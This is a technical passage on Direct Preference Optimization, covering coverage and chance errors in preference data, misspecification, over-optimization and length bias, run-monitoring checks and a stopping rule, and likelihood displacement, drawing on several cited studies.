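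It is not always a fault for the policy to give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. Chen and colleagues found low ranking accuracy in the open models they tested, as the section on the reference model and $\beta$ reports, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Still, people sample from the policy, and the implicit reward alone does not show which of two responses the policy is more likely to give them.

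### When the policy and the reference differ at the start

In standard DPO, both responses in a pair start with the same implicit reward. A low reference probability therefore gives a response no initial advantage, though it leaves more room for its reward to grow.

The implicit rewards can be large before training starts if a developer trains one model and supplies another as the reference. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −140 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, while the untrained policy gives both −110. The log-ratios are +30 and −10, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is 4 and the loss is 0.018. The policy doesn't yet favor either response, but the loss is already near zero, and the pair's weight in the gradient is under 4% of the normal starting value.

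If the reference log-probabilities are swapped, the gap starts at −4, the loss starts at 4.02, and the pair has nearly twice the normal weight. With a mismatched reference, each pair's weight in training depends on how the two models happened to differ, as well as on anything the policy has learned.

### Coverage

Whether a rare response should earn a large reward depends on the evidence in its favour, and rare responses seldom come with much. The usual term for this is coverage: how well the data, or the reference model that produced them, represent the responses a policy may come to favour. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study the case in which the reference model generated both responses in every pair. They measure coverage by the policy's average of its own probability divided by the reference probability:

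$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This coverage coefficient is 1 when the policy equals the reference model. It grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces, so a high value means poor coverage. For the two policies with equal loss in the previous section's table, it is 1.23 for policy 1 and 2.50 for policy 2, which mostly gives the unseen answer.

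Those policies stay fairly close to the reference. Suppose instead that a policy moves half of its probability to a response with a reference probability of $10^{-8}$ and scales down the other responses in proportion. Its coverage coefficient is 25 million, but its KL divergence is only 8.5, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would almost certainly not contain that response, even if every pair answered the same prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to confine a policy to responses for which there is evidence. Their alternative to DPO, χPO, therefore penalizes the ratio itself, as the section on changing the log-ratio explains.

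The coefficient also determines how much data a method needs. A method that is robust to poor coverage needs a number of comparisons proportional to the coefficient of the policy it has to match, so a modest dataset is enough if a good policy exists near the reference model. The number DPO needs depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies the model could represent, including those that put all their probability on a response no one has compared. Huang and colleagues credit this result to Zhu and colleagues, who proved it in 2023 for policies with a simple linear form. The result concerns guarantees, so a particular DPO run on poorly covered data may still turn out well.

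### One unlucky comparison

Poor coverage does harm because a worse response can win its few comparisons by chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose true reward is 1 lower than its rival's still wins 27% of comparisons. The probability that it wins the majority is about 5% if the data contain eleven comparisons of the two, but 27% if they contain only one.

When a pair of responses has been compared a hundred times with a 73–27 split, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of about 1, which is the true difference. With only one comparison, the preferred response has won every time, so the loss keeps falling as the gap in its favor grows.

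Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, call the two possible errors Type I and Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that is rare in the data wins its comparisons by chance, and the policy comes to favour it. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data loses its comparisons by chance, and the policy stops producing it. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they allow the preference pairs to come from models other than the reference model, so a response can be rare in the data but common under the reference model.

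DPO is provably prone to both errors in small examples with three responses, where each response has one logit between 0 and 1. Of $N$ comparisons, almost all are between responses 1 and 2, and on average one is between responses 1 and 3. With a probability of at least 37%, exactly one comparison involves response 3. The worse response wins that comparison 27% of the time, so the probability that response 3 appears only once and the worse response wins is at least 9.9%. The proof makes the task easier by giving DPO the best possible logits for responses 1 and 2, so it has to learn only the third.

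| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I:** true reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Type II:** true reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Reference model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In both cases the reference model was already the best policy available, and DPO made it worse. Only the unlucky comparison's part of the loss depends on the third logit, so that logit moves as far as it can in the wrong direction. Changing $\beta$ rescales this part of the loss but does not change the direction in which it pushes the logit, and no number of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 can outweigh it. The Type II case shows that a high reference probability does not prevent this, since response 3 was the reference model's most likely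 answer.

These results describe the exact minimum of the loss. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, one comparison contributes very little to the gradient, and a run that stops early would barely move the third logit. The risk is greater in long runs, where the model has already fit the common comparisons but the rare ones keep changing the logits.

### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method with a separate remedy for each error. The first part, POWER, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. It also replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is in which each response has its own weight. With weights of one over the response's length $|y|$ in tokens, the loss becomes

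$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|} + \frac{1}{|y_c|} - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\right]\right)\right] - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}\right]$$

The reference model no longer appears, so a response gains nothing from a small denominator. The final term, weighted by $\eta$, is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the Type I example, response 1 or 2 wins nearly every comparison, so this term favors them over response 3, which won once by luck. With 1,000 comparisons, any $\eta$ above 0.005 recovers the best policy. In the Type II example, response 3 never wins, so the term favors the other responses, and POWER ends up with the same uniform policy as DPO.

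The second part, dynamic labels, addresses Type II errors by letting the preference labels change during training. Suppose that all comparisons of a pair agree and that the policy starts out indifferent. Let $d$ be the difference between the two logits, $l$ the label, which starts at 1, $\alpha$ the learning rate, and $\mu$ the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. Then

$$\dot d = \alpha\mu\,\big(l - \sigma(d)\big), \qquad \dot l = -\gamma\,\big(l - \sigma(d)\big)$$

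The policy and the label move towards each other until they meet, and $\gamma$ sets the label's speed. For a rare pair with $\alpha\mu/\gamma = 0.01$, the label moves nearly the whole distance, and the learned preference only goes from 0.50 to 0.501. For a common pair with $\alpha\mu/\gamma = 100$, the learned preference reaches 0.97. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in general, preferences for rarely compared pairs stay close to the initial model, while those for frequently compared pairs approach the frequencies in the data.

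The drawback is that the policy ignores rare comparisons even when they are right. The proof also assumes that each response has its own logit and that some pairs recur often. Most language datasets compare each pair only once, so whether a pair counts as common depends on how much its update overlaps with those of similar pairs. The theorem does not cover this overlap.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama 3 8B models. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for answer length, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. SimPO, a variant described in a later section, is a useful comparison because it also drops the reference model and divides by length.

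| Preference pairs | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, sampled from the initial model | 40.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, sampled from the initial model | 44.2 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL beats DPO by 4.5 to 13 points. Dynamic labels consistently add 2.0 to 3.6 of those points, and no other change can explain that gain. POWER's own contribution is harder to isolate. It scores between slightly below SimPO and 4.2 points above it, so part of its lead over DPO may come from length normalization or from dropping the reference model, both of which SimPO also does. The benchmark measures only overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the policy favoured poor responses that won by luck or moved away from good ones that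 lost.

### When the model cannot express the true reward

More comparisons would remove the errors due to chance, but DPO can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited, accurate data. Its derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only a small subset of all reward functions as implicit rewards.

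Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns when the true reward lies outside this subset, a situation statisticians call misspecification. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ the true probability that $i$ wins, and $p^\theta_{ij}$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data, minimizing the DPO loss is the same as minimizing

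$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p^\theta_{ij}\big)$$

If the model can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts make no difference. If it cannot, reducing the error on one pair may increase it on another, and the counts determine which pairs take priority.

The example has three responses with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middling) and 1 (worst). The model has a single parameter $\theta$, which gives the middling response a logit of $\theta$, the best one $-\theta$ and the worst one 0. All three start equally likely. The table shows the result of DPO training at $\beta = 5$, depending on which responses the dataset compares.

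| Comparisons | Best | Middling | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Nearly all middling against worst | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| Nearly all middling against best | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| Nearly all best against worst | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 2.16 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

When nearly all comparisons are between the middling and the worst response, DPO correctly learns that the middling one is better. But this model can only make the middling response more likely by making the best one less likely. The policy therefore ranks the middling response first, and its average reward falls below the reference model's. This happens even though every comparison was correct and coverage was as good as it can be, with the reference model giving each of the three responses a probability of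 one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have made the best response more likely, because it uses the true rewards of all three responses, however often each pair appeared in the data.

A model with one parameter exaggerates the problem, and the general analysis uses a linear approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. The analysis is less certain to hold at the small values of $\beta$ common in practice, such as 0.1. Still, the dependence on pair counts means that two datasets with equally accurate labels can produce different policies if one compares certain kinds of responses more often.

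### Adding room for the missing reward

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each response $y$ in the dataset an extra trainable number $\delta(y)$, which is added to its implicit reward in the loss. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express. To prevent them from absorbing everything, AuxDPO restricts them to rewards that would not affect the RLHF solution:

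$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

In the three-response example, this condition requires the best and the middling response to have the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1.5 for both and 0 for the worst, the model has to fit only the difference between the best and the middling response. This gives $\theta = -0.1$ at $\beta = 5$, which is very close to the RLHF solution. The solution no longer depends on the counts, provided the comparisons link all three responses. If the data compared only the middling and the worst, $\delta$ alone could explain the result and $\theta$ would be undetermined.

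Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large $\beta$, AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution up to a small error. The proof does not carry over directly to large language models, which have far more parameters than a dataset has responses. The gradients of those responses can then all be linearly independent, in which case only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the condition exactly on the dataset. The practical version therefore replaces the condition with a penalty computed on each batch and keeps $\delta$ from shrinking to zero.

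The most informative test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before preference training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the DPO model reached 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to MMLU-Pro questions, the DPO model reached 46.6% on held-out questions and the AuxDPO model 52.0%.

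Gopalan and colleagues also varied how many of the model's parameters they trained. AuxDPO's advantage was pronounced when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if limited capacity is the cause. However, these tests checked only whether the policy gave the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one, which is weaker evidence than evaluating the answers it generates.

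## Telling from a training run whether the gap reflects quality

Developers usually monitor a DPO run with a few curves that the training software plots by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a language model training library, lists four reward metrics: the mean implicit reward of the chosen responses, that of the rejected responses, the mean reward gap and reward accuracy. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* lists the same four and the loss. All of these are computed from the preference pairs, so they measure how the policy scores existing responses and don't measure the answers it now generates.

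### What to log

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, separately | Held-out pairs | Which of the two has become more or less likely |
| Both log-ratios | The same, minus the stored reference values | How far each has moved since the start |
| Reward gap and reward accuracy | The same pairs | How well the policy fits the preference labels |
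| KL divergence from the reference model | Fresh samples from the policy | How far the policy's own answers have moved |
| Response length | The same samples | Whether answers are getting longer |
| Win rate against the reference model's answers | A judge who compares the samples | Whether answers are getting better |

The first three rows take little extra computation because the loss already uses these log-probabilities. For the others, the policy must generate answers, ideally to the same few hundred held-out prompts each time. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of those answers, so the code that computes implicit rewards can compute it too.

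The judge should be independent of the training signal. If the model that labelled the pairs overrates long or confident answers, DPO learns this bias from the labels. If the same model were also the judge, it would then score the longer or more confident answers as an improvement.

Developers should also check the scale of the logged numbers. In the guide's sample output, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. An extra factor of $\beta = 0.1$ would explain the discrepancy. The logged loss of 0.684 shows that 0.0215 is the real gap, because an average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average gap, which is 0.692 for a gap of 0.0021 and 0.682 for a gap of 0.0215.

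The next table compares two runs to show why the chosen and rejected log-probabilities need separate curves. Both runs start from a reference model that gives each response a log-probability of −100, and both use $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
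| Run 1 | −95 | −115 | +5 | −15 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Run 2 | −110 | −130 | −10 | −30 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

Both runs rank the pair correctly, so their reward accuracy is also the same. But compared with the start of training, the chosen response has become about 150 times more likely in run 1 and about 22,000 times less likely in run 2.

The effect of a 22,000-fold fall in the response's probability depends on how the fall is distributed over its tokens. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each by only about 10%. If it is all on one token, the policy will almost never write that token in that place again. A large fall is therefore a reason to look at the log-ratios of individual tokens, including the outliers discussed in the section on protecting the chosen response.

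### Should the chosen response become less likely?

Researchers disagree about whether run 2 is a sign of trouble. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the chosen responses should become less likely under the usual training recipe. Their starting point is the identity from the first section for the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

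This average starts at zero, so it has to fall if the policy learns anything. The average reward of the chosen responses also has to fall if developers first fine-tuned the reference model on them, as they commonly do.

The summarization runs described earlier, in which both rewards fell, included this fine-tuning. In a comparison run without it, the average reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses kept a positive reward. In a robotics task with contrastive preference learning, a related method, implicit rewards rose when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning.

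The same algebra shows how far the argument reaches. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the chosen responses come, whatever it is. Their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The chosen responses gain reward on average if training brings the policy closer to $q$ than the reference model was. When the reference model already imitates $q$ perfectly, the policy cannot get any closer, so the average can only fall and a negative value is unremarkable. If the chosen responses come from experts or a stronger model that the reference model has never imitated, the policy may be able to get much closer to $q$. The average then doesn't have to fall, so a negative value needs an explanation.

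Even in the first case, the identity gives only the direction of the change, not which responses gain the lost probability. In the earlier three-response example, the two policies with equal loss have average log-ratios of −0.12 and −0.93 over the reference model's responses. Both values are negative, as the identity requires, but neither shows whether the unseen answer is any good. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that under this recipe, DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting".

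The evidence from win rates lies between the two positions. In the later over-optimization study by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first while the chosen reward fell, then declined once that reward had dropped past a certain point.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Cohere's Command R with DPO and two related losses, then used a separate reward model to score their answers to 433 prompts. The models tended to score best when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses were intermediate. A curve fitted the relation between the chosen response's log-probability and the win probability about 25% better than a straight line. However, models that kept the probability of the chosen responses higher did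 better on factual questions, so the best log-probability depends on the task.

Two other papers treat a falling chosen reward as a defect. *BPO* (2025) reports that the chosen reward fell throughout training under DPO and several variants, and proposes a loss that keeps it positive and rising. A rising chosen reward does not by itself show that the answers improved. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks that require calling software tools. One configuration improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another scored almost zero on banking, and a third lost much of its earlier ability on airline and retail tasks. Across all 16, a positive chosen reward was a better guide to good checkpoints than the gap or reward accuracy.

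These results fit the earlier point that the harm depends on what the chosen responses were. In the tool-calling tasks they were correct sequences of actions, whereas a forum post has many acceptable summaries. A negative chosen reward is a useful warning sign in tasks with correct answers, but requiring a positive value would have rejected good summarization models.

### What happened to win rates

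This 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues is still the most detailed one of win rates during DPO. They tested 63 combinations of seven $\beta$ values, three sizes of Pythia model (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). Each run made one pass through about 92,000 pairs. They also evaluated four checkpoints along the way, using 256 held-out posts for each evaluation.

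The hump-shaped win rates described earlier appeared with all three losses. At small $\beta$, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 steps at 128 pairs per step. The learning rate rose for the first 150 steps, so the win rate began to decline soon after the learning rate reached its maximum.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, performed worst and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, kept its policies closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

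To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula from the earlier work on reward models by Gao and colleagues. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, though, so the data support the existence of a peak more than this particular formula. The constants also depend on the model and the data, so a developer can't use them to predict the peak of a new run.

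Reward accuracy showed little or no relation to the win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) attributes this to the loss not preventing the model from moving probability to bad responses outside the training data. According to the paper, this is why it can help to stop training very early, long before any sign of overfitting, or to choose checkpoints directly by win rate.

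The Pythia models are small and old by current standards, and summarization is a narrow task. A check with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data showed the same trade-off, but that model is also small. Besides Shi and colleagues, two later groups repeated the measurement on newer models. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a gold reward model for both labelling and judging, as Gao and colleagues had. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trained for several epochs on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models.

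| Study | Models | Judge | When DPO's results began to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4 Turbo | After about 25% of an epoch, at small $\beta$ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Gold reward model | After 30–40% of the data, at $\beta = 0.01$ |
| Shi and colleagues | Command R, 7B and 35B | Reward model | After about 1,000 steps (half an epoch), in runs with very large gaps |
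| Barla and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | After the first few epochs |

The decline is therefore not limited to small models. Its timing ranges from a quarter of an epoch to several epochs, so no fixed amount of training is a safe choice. The studies also differ in data, $\beta$, learning rate and judge, so the table can't show whether larger models resist over-optimization for longer.

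Barla and colleagues also tested the most common stopping rule in machine learning, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. For DPO, this rule selected a checkpoint with a lower win rate than the best one. Held-out pairs show whether the policy has memorized its training pairs, but not where it has moved probability outside the pairs.

Some developers choose checkpoints by the reward gap. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* did this for a DPO model trained on its own samples, keeping the checkpoint with the largest gap and treating it as the last point before the model's answers lost their variety. This is more defensible when the model keeps generating new pairs, because the gap depends on what the model currently writes and can shrink when its answers become alike. On a fixed dataset the gap tends to keep growing, so the same rule would usually select the last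 checkpoint.

A growing gap can also accompany real progress. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual learning in frontier models, reward accuracy and the gap rose across two stages of DPO, and so did performance on held-out tasks. The report measured progress with reward@k, the reward a model can reach in $k$ attempts at a task. The final model beat its starting point at every value of $k$ tested and in every group of tasks. Testing several values of $k$ helps detect whether a model has become more reliable on one attempt but lost good answers that it used to find occasionally.

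### Length, the best-documented symptom

DPO models most familiarly gain reward without quality by writing longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and on the forum-post summaries. The preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longer when $\beta$ was smaller.

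To find the cause, Park and colleagues fitted a straight line to the implicit reward as a function of length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward on the dataset's responses, but 30–46% of it on the policy's own answers. A developer who checks for length bias only on the preference pairs would therefore miss it.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression for each model size and checkpoint, on samples from the policy:

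$$\rho_\theta(y) = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens, $\gamma$ is the average log-ratio gained per token, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and it explained more when $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference. This may be because a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

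Biased labels may not be the only cause. The log-ratio is summed over tokens, so an average gain of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 for a 200-token response and 20 for a 400-token one. Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this sum makes DPO depend on length, apart from any bias in the labels. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same argument and reports that a corrected loss shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

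Park and colleagues' own correction subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original RLHF problem. Solving for the reward as before gives a DPO loss with one extra term:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta\rho_\theta(y_r) + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so the log-ratios have to account for less. At the start of training, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ is 0.5 for every pair in standard DPO. With the correction, if $\alpha = 0.01$ and the responses differ by 60 tokens, the corresponding weight is 0.35 when the chosen response is longer and 0.65 when it is shorter. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

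The correction also changed the course of training. In the dialogue experiment with $\beta = 0.1$, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The corrected run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, less than 40% of the KL divergence, and answers almost half as long.

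GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues suspect that this bias produced the early peak, because standard DPO quickly gained what it could from longer answers and then learned little else. A raw win rate can therefore reward the same fault as the implicit reward, so the judge's score needs a correction for length or a comparison of answers of similar length.

Length is also only one symptom of over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to their summarization runs, the win rates still rose and then fell. A model whose answers have stayed short may have over-optimized in some other way.

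*From r to Q* includes a test that exposes the problem without further training. Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and continues the most likely ones. They show that, for a DPO model, this amounts to searching for responses with a high learned reward. Five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over ordinary generation. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and win rates fell, even though the judge was biased towards longer ones. A developer can run the same test on any checkpoint. If adding beams makes the responses worse, the model's most likely responses are not its best.

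### Changes in the next-token distribution

Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs that can be measured without a judge. Their main candidate is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose and then fell, and its peak often coincided with the peak in win probability.

A two-token example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the token from the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.8 and its alternative with 0.2, giving an entropy of 0.72 bits. As DPO makes the chosen token less likely, both probabilities approach 0.5 and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The answers become more varied, which helps at first. If the chosen token's probability keeps falling to 0.2, the entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the alternative is now more likely, even though no one may ever have preferred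 it.

The hinge loss, a version of SLiC, failed differently. Entropy kept rising, while the ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Such a model writes more randomly and may switch languages mid-answer. Logging entropy and the total probability of the top ten tokens detects both failures.

These signals take little compute to track, but the evidence that they work comes from one group, which used a reward model as its judge. Falling entropy can also be harmless, as when a model becomes more certain of correct answers to arithmetic questions. The turning point is a good reason to evaluate a checkpoint before deciding whether to stop training.

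### An order of checks and a stopping rule

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Before the first step, confirm that the loss is 0.693 and every log-ratio is zero. Any other values mean that the policy and the reference model differ or that the software computes their probabilities differently.
2. On held-out pairs, plot the chosen and the rejected log-probabilities separately. If the chosen ones fall, consider where those responses came from. For correct solutions or the work of a stronger model, treat the fall as a fault. For samples from the SFT model, expect some decrease and rely on the later checks.
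3. Sample answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint. Record their length, their KL divergence, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the share of the implicit reward that length explains. Answers longer than both the reference model's and the chosen responses are a clear warning.
4. Have an independent judge compare these answers with the reference model's, in random order and with a correction for length.
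5. Test abilities that the preference data barely cover, such as factual recall and the refusal of dangerous requests, which can decline even in training meant to strengthen it.

Checkpoints should be saved about every tenth of the first epoch, since several of the peaks above came before the halfway point. A reasonable rule is to stop when the length-corrected win rate has stayed clearly below its best value for two checkpoints in a row, and return to the best one. If several checkpoints are too close to separate, the one with the lowest KL divergence is preferable because it has changed least for the same benefit. A checkpoint that fails the fifth check should be rejected whatever its win rate. This rule combines results from separate studies, and its intervals are a matter of judgement.

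What counts as "clearly below" depends on the number of prompts. With 256 prompts, as in the 2024 study, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 2 points could easily be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points. When many checkpoints are compared, the one with the highest win rate is also likely to have benefited from luck. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer would, on average, score almost 5 points above its true level with 256 prompts. A final comparison between the selected checkpoint and the reference model therefore needs prompts that were not used in the selection.

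## Choosing and filtering preference pairs

Monitoring reveals a failing run only after training has begun, but some problems come from the preference pairs themselves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces likelihood displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and proposes a score that finds such pairs before training.

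### When preferring "No" to "Never" produces "Yes"

Their simplest experiment uses prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it. The answer is a single token. They gave three open models a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained them with DPO on one prompt at a time, for 100 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

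| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Contrary tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

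When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as lowercase "yes", but when they had similar meanings, words with a contrary meaning often gained. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Shifting from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, while shifting from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic because the model now agrees with a statement its developers wanted it to reject.

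The harmful phase could be short. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, the probability of the chosen "No" dipped during training, but after 100 steps it was 0.84 higher than at the start. The table shows how far probability can swing during a run, and the final model's output depends on when training stops.

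Even so, the experiment rules out several factors as necessary causes. It used one prompt and one-token answers, so there were no conflicts between pairs and no shared endings. An eight-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for a single comparison. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues used to explain falling chosen rewards. In Llama-3-8B without that step, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. However, shifts to unrelated or contrary words were rarer in the runs without initial fine-tuning and appeared only in Gemma-2B.

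### How similarity sends probability elsewhere

A language model computes the logits for the next token in two stages. The network first turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. Every token's logit then changes in proportion to

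$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

This also applies to tokens that appear in neither response. The next table uses invented two-component vectors, whose first component runs from negative answers to positive ones. "Never" is more negative than "No", so the first component of $W_c - W_r = (1, 1)$ is positive. The step adds half of each inner product to the corresponding token's logit.

| Token | Unembedding | Inner product with (1, 1) | Probability before | Probability after |
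|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −4 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes (unseen) | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

"No" is now 16 times as likely as "Never", up from six times, so the loss has improved. But moving away from "Never" also meant moving towards "Yes", which gained most of the probability. This can also happen with real vectors. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of length 3.14 at right angles to "No" and one of only 0.16 along it.

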